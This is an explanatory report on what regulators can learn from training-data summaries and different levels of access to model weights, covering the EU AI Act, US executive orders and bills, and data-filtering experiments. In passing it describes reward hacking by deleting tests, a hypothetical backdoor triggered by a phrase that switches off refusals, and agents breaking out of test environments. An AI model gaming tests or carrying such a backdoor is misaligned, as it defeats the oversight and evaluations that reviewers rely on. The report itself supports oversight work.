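# Disclosing training data and model weights to regulators: what a review can and cannot learn

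## Training data, weights and the forms that disclosure takes

What an AI model can do depends largely on its training data and its weights, the numbers it learns from that data. Outsiders see neither for most leading commercial models. Governments that review frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) now ask for information about both, or propose to. In the European Union, developers publish a summary of their training content under the AI Act. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release, as De Mooy describes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). The reviewer may be a government body, or an auditor who works for one or under its rules.

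### How developers train a model

A language model is a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, which start out close to random. In pre-training, the developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens (words or parts of words) and runs them through the program. At each point, the program computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training software works out which direction to move each weight to make the actual next token more probable, and moves it slightly that way. The set of directions is called the gradient. Over trillions of tokens, the model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages and much else. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage from its training text, but the weights contain no index of the documents, so a reviewer cannot simply read the training data from them.

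Post-training turns this text predictor into a usable assistant. The developer continues training on a smaller set of example answers, a step called fine-tuning, and collects judgements about which of two answers is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions crowd workers who select preferred answers and try to provoke bad ones. The developer also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a practice task, a grading program or another model scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

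Gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), although more computing power in initial training still helps. A reviewer who asks only about the pre-training text will therefore miss a growing part of what explains a model's capabilities. One of these techniques, letting a model use more computing power while it answers, changes neither the data nor the weights, so disclosing both in full would not reveal it.

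Training produces many files of weights. Developers save snapshots during training and often keep a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, so a regulator requesting "the weights" has to specify which version it wants.

### The kinds of training data

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both follow the European form, which sorts data mainly by where it came from. Between them they give an example of nearly every category:

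- Public datasets that somebody else has already gathered. Both companies name Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and neither names another dataset.
- Web pages that the developer's own crawler collects. OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, supplied pages from about 2018 to December 2025.
- Licensed and other private data, such as the non-public archives that OpenAI obtains through partnerships.
- User data. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions where users allow it, and on material from its own employees' use of internal models.
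- Synthetic data, which an AI model produces. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 among others, and Anthropic used some models that it has never put on the market.
- Commissioned or purchased material. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals who created examples of real office work, while Anthropic lists "acquired physical texts".

The form's categories are less distinct than they appear. OpenAI answered "other" when asked whether it had licensed data commercially, and explained that its partnerships cover several things at once. It answered "no" to training on user interactions with the model and "yes" to training on interactions with its other services, including ChatGPT. Anthropic answered "yes" to both. Someone who compared only the answers about interactions with the model would wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on its users' conversations.

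Practice tasks fit the form worst. Suppose a developer gives a model a faulty piece of software, lets it edit the files, and rewards it when an automatic test passes. The text of the task may fill half a page, but the model learns mostly from its own attempts, which did not exist before training began, and what it learns depends on the grading rule. If the model can pass by deleting the test, it may learn to delete tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on it. A reviewer would need the tasks, the model's tools and the grading rules to understand such training, and a list of documents contains none of these. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" as a type of text but gives no further detail.

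### How deep a disclosure of data can go

The least detailed form of disclosure names only categories of data. Anthropic's system card describes all of the training data in one sentence, as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. A descriptive summary adds sizes, dates, languages and types of source. The GPT-5.5 summary does this in seven pages. It gives the size of the text as more than 10 trillion tokens, but it describes the most important websites only by type, such as patent repositories or government resources. A list of sources would name the sites, datasets and suppliers, ideally with the quantity from each. Inspection goes further and lets the reviewer search or sample the data itself, perhaps by sending queries to a system that the developer runs.

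This ladder measures detail, which is not always relevant to danger. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose a different scale for people who test whether a model could help with something like a biological weapon. The minimal level includes the topics and websites that the developer excluded, and the dual-use topics (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) that it left in. The substantial level adds the proportion of dual-use material, broken down by language, and an estimate of how much got past the filters. They ask for the full numerical composition, the methods for selecting data and generating synthetic data, and the ability to query the datasets only at the comprehensive level. OpenAI's seven pages fall short of the minimal level, because OpenAI reports that it filtered for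 safety and screened out sites notorious for copyright infringement but names no hazardous subject that it removed or kept.

### Two meanings of weight access

"Weight access" can mean the ability of the public, an employee or a thief to obtain the weights, or a reviewer's permission to examine them. The two vary independently. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so a reviewer needs no permission to study the released version, though the training data and any unreleased versions may remain unavailable. The developer of a closed model might restrict the weights to a few dozen employees and still invite a government team to study them on its premises. It might also secure the weights poorly and give reviewers no access. "Who can obtain the weights" and "reviewer access" are less ambiguous terms.

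The least a developer can disclose about a model's weights is who can obtain them. This gives the reviewer no access to the weights, while every higher level of disclosure involves some reviewer access.

Under black-box access, the reviewer sends inputs to the model and sees only the outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, treats this as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under review. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule failures out. The results also depend on which version of the model the reviewer tests. For Charnock and colleagues, black-box access can include the use of a helpful-only model, the option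 to switch off the filters, and a view of the model's written reasoning, so two reviewers can both report black-box access after very different tests.

Grey-box access adds some further information or control, commonly the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. The model computes a raw score z, called a logit, for every token, and the probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-token answer once in a thousand times. A reviewer who draws a thousand answers has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.999 to the power of 1,000), but a reviewer with access to the probabilities can see how likely it is from a single query. For a longer answer, the reviewer multiplies the probabilities of its tokens in sequence. Grey-box access may also include limited fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities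 that ordinary prompting does not.

White-box access lets the reviewer examine the model's weights and internal computations, including activations (the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (which show how a small change would alter the result). The reviewer can do this without holding a copy of the weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on systems the developer controls, and the reviewer works on them through a remote interface or in a secure room on site. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of methods, this allows every test of the model that full white-box access allows. Giving the reviewer a copy removes the dependence on the developer's machines but adds another place from which the weights could be stolen.

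Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning under white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box. Definitions also differ on training data. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, white-box access typically excludes it, and Casper and colleagues put data, code and documentation in a separate class, "outside-the-box" access. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include training data in their definition of white-box access. A rule that grants "white-box access" without defining it leaves room for dispute over what the developer must provide. A list of permitted operations would be clearer.

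Such a list should also include time. Charnock and colleagues note that the European code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week of white-box access may be less useful than a month of shallower access.

### The model and the system around it

A deployed AI system combines a model with standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model work through a task in many steps, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. Developers can build different systems around the same weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to the general public with filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted users with some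 of those blocks relaxed.

A test of Fable therefore measures the model and its filters together. If Fable declines a question about a pathogen, the reviewer cannot tell from the reply alone whether a filter intervened, post-training led the model to refuse, or the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Brundage and colleagues accordingly list two kinds of system access: production versions with every mitigation in place, for judging real-world behaviour, and low-mitigation versions, for measuring capability. Reviewers also need to check the developer's own description of a system. Anthropic writes in its executive summary that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but later in the same document that it has none.

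A copy of the weights has the opposite limitation. It includes the refusal training but not the filters and monitoring, which are separate from the weights. A reviewer can learn from it roughly what a thief would get, but little about what an ordinary customer can do with the product.

### Four questions for a reviewer

How much disclosure is enough depends on what the reviewer wants to find out. A reviewer may want to know what the model can do, which calls for elicitation, a deliberate effort to bring out its best performance. The reviewer may also look for hidden faults, such as a backdoor, a trained-in response to a trigger that ordinary tests would never include. Another question is who could misuse the model, which depends on who can obtain the weights and how well the safeguards hold. The reviewer may also want to know whether the developer's statements are true. Brundage and colleagues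 would have auditors check a company's claims in every area of risk they cover, from deliberate misuse to the theft of a model.

A hypothetical model, Heron, shows how what a review can learn changes with the level of disclosure. Heron's developer trained it on 12 trillion tokens of web text, code, licensed journals and synthetic data. The developer tried to filter out virology papers, but the filter worked only in English, so papers in Portuguese got through. A contractor supplied practice tasks in which Heron searched for security flaws in software. Someone also planted web pages that taught Heron to stop refusing harmful requests when a specific odd phrase appears. Sixty employees can copy the weights, but the developer has declared only twenty-five.

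| Level of disclosure | What the reviewer of Heron learns | What the reviewer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data: category labels | The data includes web text, code, journals and synthetic data | The quantities, the filtering, the practice tasks |
| Data: descriptive summary | 12 trillion tokens in many languages, "filtered for safety" | That the filter worked only in English |
| Data: list of sources | Portuguese virology journals and a security contractor are among the suppliers | Whether the papers survived the filter, and how the contractor's tasks reward success |
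| Data: inspection | A search in Portuguese returns virology papers | What Heron learned from them, and that the planted pages exist, unless a search happens to turn them up |
| Weights: statement of who can obtain them | "Twenty-five employees" | The true number, and anything about Heron's behaviour |
| Black-box access to the product | Heron declines virology questions | Whether it cannot answer or will not |
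| Black-box access to a helpful-only version, filters off | Heron answers many virology questions correctly | The trigger phrase, unless the reviewer guesses it |
| Grey-box access | How probable a harmful answer is, even when Heron rarely gives one, and what light fine-tuning brings out | Which internal computations produce the answer |
| Hosted white-box access | Possibly the backdoor, through a gradient-guided search for inputs that switch off refusals | Whether the hosted weights are the ones in the product |
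| A copy of the weights | The same results, on machines that the developer cannot observe | The training data, and whether the copy matches the product |

A reviewer can detect the virology problem in two ways. Inspecting the data shows whether the papers were in the training set, and testing Heron without filters shows whether it has the knowledge. Neither finding implies the other, since Heron might have learned nothing from the papers or learned its virology from textbooks. The backdoor is harder to find. A reviewer with the whole dataset would have to know what to search for among 12 trillion tokens, and a reviewer with the weights has better tools but no guarantee of success. No test of Heron will expose the false headcount, so the reviewer needs the access records of the servers where the developer keeps the weights.

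## What regulators ask for and why

Whether a real reviewer could obtain Heron's training data, weights or access records would depend on where its developer did business. The European Union requires developers to describe their data and lets regulators demand more. In the United States, the main federal programme is voluntary and its rules are unpublished. One Senate bill would let the Department of Energy request the data and weights directly. These measures differ partly because their drafters wanted the information for different purposes.

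### Why a regulator would ask

No government can examine every model closely, so regulators need an easy way to choose which ones to examine. They usually go by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The kind of training data can also help, because a model trained on DNA or protein sequences may be hazardous at a size where a general chatbot would be harmless. A compute threshold set for chatbots would miss such a model.

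Information about training data also helps testers prepare. A reviewer who knew that Portuguese journals had supplied data to Heron's developer would ask some virology questions in Portuguese, and one who saw a security contractor on the list of suppliers would plan hacking tests. Testers can work without this information, but they then spend part of a short review finding out what the developer already knew.

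Regulators also want to check developers' claims. They learn little from the phrase "filtered for safety" until they see the filter's rules or a sample of the data that passed it. They also need evidence to check a statement that only twenty-five employees can copy the weights.

After an incident, investigators try to trace what led to it. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment, they may want to know which training tasks rewarded that kind of behaviour. If a copy of a closed model turns up on a criminal forum, they need to know who held the weights. Both investigations depend on records the developer made before anything went wrong, which is a reason to require documentation even if nobody reads it at first.

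Copyright and privacy law call for different information. A novelist wants to know whether a developer copied her books, and a data protection authority wants to know whether the training set contains medical records. A useful disclosure for them names websites, publishers and datasets. Such a summary could fully answer the novelist's question without mentioning any of the hazardous topics a biosecurity tester would ask about.

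### Two descriptions of the data under the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, a broader class than frontier models. Article 53, which is in force, requires each provider (the company that places the model on the European market) to describe its training data once for regulators and once for the public.

The version for regulators is more detailed. Annex XI to the Act lists what it must contain, including "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", such as cleaning and filtering. The provider must also record the number of data points, their scope and main characteristics, how it obtained and selected the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. According to the European Commission, providers supply this documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises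 general-purpose models.

Curation is the item with the most bearing on safety, because it includes the filtering a developer would use to remove virology papers, for example. Annex XI requires the provider to describe its curation methods but does not expressly require a list of the subjects removed. Even the minimal level that Charnock and colleagues propose would include that list.

The Model Documentation Form turns the Annex into a questionnaire. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that gives model providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Providers use the form to report the type of data, such as text or images, and where it came from, with categories such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data. The form also marks which answers are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies that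 build products on the model. Providers that refuse to sign the code still have the same duties under the Act. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers to sign the code or comply with its three chapters in another way.

The public version comes from Article 53(1)(d), which requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content on the Commission's template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act that calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes trade secrets into account. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the intended readers as "parties with legitimate interests, such as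 copyright holders". A form designed for those readers was unlikely to collect much about biology or hacking, which helps explain why OpenAI's seven-page summary for GPT-5.5 names no hazardous subject.

The template has three main sections with narrative answers, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A provider that continues to train a model after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is material. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Mandatory Template for Disclosing AI Training Data* (2025) gives 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models already in use in the EU before August 2025, so a missing summary for one of these models is not necessarily a breach before then.

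A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, does not have to keep the regulators' documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for danger on a scale that affects the whole European market. The provider must still publish the summary. This distinction makes some sense, because publishing the weights does not reveal the training data.

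The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity. The cybersecurity duty is about limiting who can obtain the weights, and it does not give reviewers permission to examine them.

### What the Commission can demand, and what it has demanded

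Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers keep under the Act and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and must warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The power to request further information may matter more than Annex XI. The Commission could follow a question about how a provider secures its weights with a request for the list of employees who can copy them, or a question about risk assessment with a request for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning.

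The Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another, so API access is normally black-box or grey-box. Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that they fall under "further appropriate technical means", since source code is also a closely guarded secret. A provider could reply that the drafters named source code but left out weights, and that testing through an API would be enough. The wording supports either argument, so it is uncertain whether a reviewer in Europe has a right to white-box access.

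The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes. Fines for providers of general-purpose models are capped at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The first formal requests went out that same month, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though they reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It required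 them to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

The Commission has mostly asked about data and safety separately. Mondaq describes the data requests as serving transparency and copyright, and the safety requests as covering evaluation, security and monitoring. Neither set appears to treat training data as evidence about dangerous capabilities, although it could be. The requests may have gone further than the published descriptions, because Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which contains the safety obligations.

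The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing may be the quickest way to expose a false statement about who can obtain the weights. For example, any of the thirty-five undeclared employees at Heron's developer could report that the official headcount is wrong.

etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), drawing on reporting by the German news site Heise, links the formal requests to incidents in which AI agents acted outside their permitted limits. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could evaluate models, demand mitigation and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new that the Commission has publicly mentioned a recall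 in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on providers' statements, but it declined to discuss details, according to etailment. It is therefore unknown whether a provider would have to place its weights in such an environment or only connect the environment to a hosted model.

### The repealed American reporting rule

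The United States once had a federal reporting rule about model weights. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the government to collect regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights, what physical and digital protections they used, and how the models performed in adversarial tests. The rule did not entitle federal staff to examine the weights.

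Unlike the other instruments here, the order also used the type of training data to set the reporting threshold. The general threshold was 10^26 operations, but for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The rule was easy to apply, but the word "primarily" was a weakness, because a general model trained on a great deal of genetic data and far more ordinary text would have come under the higher threshold.

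President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The federal programme he set up in 2026 does not restore the compulsory reports.

### A voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is in force. It instructs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government "access to covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The review can therefore come well before any public launch. The order does not use the words "training data" or "weights", and it expressly rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance.

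Under this order, agencies develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as covered. Testing has an advantage over a threshold based on compute or data because it directly measures the capability that worries the government. But it requires a working model and a willing developer, whereas a company can report compute and data categories during training. Because the designation depends only on cyber capability, a model that was dangerous only in biology might never qualify.

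The Congressional Research Service warns that companies that take part could still face "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results". It also points out that the voluntary structure leaves gaps if major developers decline, officials draw the criteria narrowly, or 30 days is too short.

How voluntary the process is in practice is debatable. The law firm Pillsbury calls it "voluntary, but operationally consequential". The Congressional Research Service says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance. A company that has seen a competitor receive such an order may not feel free to refuse a request for information.

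Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was also to "receive access to major new models" before and after release. That phrase leaves unclear whether NIST could do more than send prompts, and it does not mention training data. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all frontier companies.

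The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that tests frontier models. The public now learns little from its work. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent to the White House in June, concerns reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Such a small organisation would struggle to inspect trillions of tokens of training data even if a developer offered them.

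### The unpublished framework

The government finished its framework in August 2026 and has kept it private, so outsiders know about it through people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. *Scoop* and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) both report that companies learned they should submit models as close to launch as possible.

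A late submission gives reviewers something close to the product customers will use, but leaves little time to act on a finding about the training data. If reviewers learned in the last month that a filter had failed, the developer could add safeguards or delay the launch, but it could not quickly retrain the model from scratch.

Axios's sources say the models would be kept in high-security environments during the review, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Whoever stores the models would also hold their weights, but the report does not establish whether that would be the government or the developer, or whether reviewers could examine the weights or only run the model. It is also unclear which trusted partners would get early access and whether any foreign government, such as the British one, would qualify.

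The framework does not cover open-weight models, and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them once released. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies in a closed meeting on 4 August that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be subject to testing. The scheme is voluntary, so it could hardly have compelled those rivals anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

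The exemption also has a practical defence, because the government can test published weights without anyone's permission. But it can do so only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the copies. A review before release is therefore most useful for open-weight models, and their American developers could have taken part in one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if competitors faced the same burden. That is a reason to treat his position with caution, but it does not refute the argument for reviewing open-weight models before release. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argued against any compulsory regime, saying it would be obsolete within 48 hours.

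Attempts to obtain the framework's text have failed so far. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), filed on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, asked the Commerce Department for the complete framework. The organisation then sued Commerce, the Treasury and two White House offices. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that an administration with a record of favouring some companies and punishing others should not decide on releases under secret rules. CBS News found the framework still unpublished on 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy that month. Until someone publishes or leaks the text, outsiders cannot tell whether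 the government asks participants for training data or weights.

A separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, commits six companies to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aimed to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. An auditor with good access could check claims about data and security, but these milestones do not commit the companies to showing the government their data or weights.

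### Bills in Congress

The broadest request comes from a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938, 2025) would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide the materials the programme needs "on request". The department could ask for the underlying code, the "data used to train" the system and its "model weights or other adjustable parameters", among other things. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

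This is weight access in the reviewer's sense, and the wording would allow the department to demand a copy. The bill's stated purpose is to collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, an adversary using a system as a weapon, and "scheming" (a system deceiving the people who design or operate it). The bill also covers open-source releases, which the White House framework reportedly excludes. It provides for classified testing but has no specific rules on how the department would store the weights or who could see them. The fine has no stated upper limit, so a developer would take a serious financial risk by refusing a request it considered excessive. The bill is still a proposal. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee when it was introduced in September 2025.

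A more recent draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals mainly with keeping the weights safe. Large developers would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that covers the protection of "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A developer with good reason to believe that someone had accessed, altered or taken a frontier model's weights without authorisation would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The mandatory transparency report for each new model would cover its languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its training data.

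Reviewers could nonetheless get to the training data through auditors. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer's auditor timely access to all materials, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The largest developers would also have to retain a separately licensed verification organisation with similar rights. For the compliance audit, the developer could insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying. The licensed organisation would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, which would help readers tell whether it found nothing or was not allowed to look. Whether the training data is "reasonably necessary" would probably depend on the claim under audit. An auditor verifying a data filter would have a strong argument for access to the data, while one checking who can copy the weights would not.

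The other House draft, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require disclosures about training data but not weights. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules requiring a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the sources of training data, the same phrase as in the EU Act, and a broad description of the data's size and composition. Some of the information would go to the public and some only to the FTC. Companies would also report how their models perform on questions about subjects such as biological weapons, elections and lending. Fully open-source models would be exempt, but the draft does not define the term. If it meant only that the weights were public, the exemption would cover models whose training data nobody outside the company had seen.

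Both House texts are drafts rather than law.

### California's two laws

California has two relevant laws in force, one covering training data and the other covering weights. SB 53, the law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. It does not require them to describe the training data or give state officials the weights. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law counts the theft of weights as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that harmed no one would not qualify, though it would matter a great deal to anyone assessing who can obtain the model. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same words but omits the condition about injury, so it would require developers to report the theft itself.

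AB 2013 applies to generative AI generally, including systems far below the frontier. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets that gives the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. It must also cover any cleaning or modification of the data and any use of synthetic data. These disclosures mainly serve copyright owners and people concerned about their privacy, although the items on cleaning and synthetic data could give a safety reviewer a place to start. The developer xAI has challenged the law in court.

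### The instruments side by side

The table separates the two meanings of weight access. "None" means that the instrument makes no specific request of that kind.

| Instrument and status | Training data | Who can obtain the weights | Reviewer's access to the model | Main reasons served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 53, Annex XI (in force) | Type, provenance and curation, on request | None | None | Checking claims, preparing tests |
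| EU public summary (in force) | Published summary by source | None | None | Copyright and privacy |
| EU Articles 91 and 92 (in force) | Anything needed to assess compliance | Anything needed to assess compliance | API or "further" means, weights not named | Checking claims, tracing incidents |
| Executive Order 14110 (repealed) | Biological data lowered the reporting threshold | Possession and protection | None, test results only | Choosing models |
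| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | None in the order, framework unpublished | None in the order, framework unpublished | Up to 30 days, form unspecified | Choosing models, testing |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | The data itself, on request | None | Weights and code, on request | Testing, assessing the risk of incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Only what auditors need | Security measures, reports of theft | Only what auditors need | Checking claims, tracing incidents |
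| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (proposed) | Sources, size and composition | None | None | Public information, checking claims |
| California SB 53 (in force) | None | Published security practices | None | Tracing some incidents |
| California AB 2013 (in force) | Published summary | None | None | Copyright and privacy |

China takes another approach and has providers of generative AI sample their training data for unlawful content.

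These rules differ in how well they would expose Heron's faults. The English-only filter is the easiest for a European regulator to discover, because the developer must document its filtering and the AI Office can ask which languages the filter covered. In the United States, participants in the federal review might be asked the same question, but nobody outside the review can confirm whether they are. The false headcount would have been a false report to the government under Executive Order 14110. Today, a European request about security could reveal that the number was false if the developer answered truthfully, and an auditor under the FRONTIER Act could compare the number with the server logs.

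The planted web pages are harder to find by any of these routes, because finding them would take prolonged work on the data or the weights. S. 2938 would permit such work, but Article 92 permits it only on a generous reading of "further appropriate technical means".

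## What categories of training data say about a model's capabilities

Most rules now in force require a description of the training data, not the data itself. A regulator who judges a model's danger from that description assumes that the model's capabilities depend on what its data contain, that the declared categories are detailed enough to reveal dangerous content, and that the model cannot do what its data did not cover.

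Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that, in biology, the type of data a model is trained on is "intimately tied" to its capabilities, and they want governments to control access to the most dangerous new pathogen data. Experiments support this link fairly well for factual knowledge. The inference from training data to capabilities is much weaker when a regulator has only a list of data categories, or when the model can search the web.

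### Experiments that remove part of the data

Researchers can test whether a capability depends on certain data by training two models that differ only in whether they see that data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with language models of 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), filtering the training data to try to keep some models ignorant of the biology behind biological weapons. As a safer stand-in for real weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as dual-use virology.

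Their filter started with a blocklist of technical terms. For the main stage of pre-training, they removed every document containing at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the total. For a shorter final stage, they compared this strict rule with a looser one, in which a classifier (a small model that sorts texts) reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the permitted text more than once.

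The filtered models did no better than chance on questions they had to answer without seeing the options side by side, and their scores in other subjects did not fall. The format of the test affected the scores. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original multiple-choice questions, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the missing biology back through fine-tuning. The filter's effect withstood up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards could withstand. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for such a run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues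 had anticipated the objection that fine-tuning is cheap, and replied that good data would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who already had suitable text would not face that cost.

The filter also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and use facts they had not learned in training.

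*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker result from Anthropic. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a model from scratch on what remained. Its accuracy on hazardous questions fell by 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%, and the model's margin above that fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Even the unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering a model that would otherwise have real expertise. Anthropic describes the model only as medium-sized and left its resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

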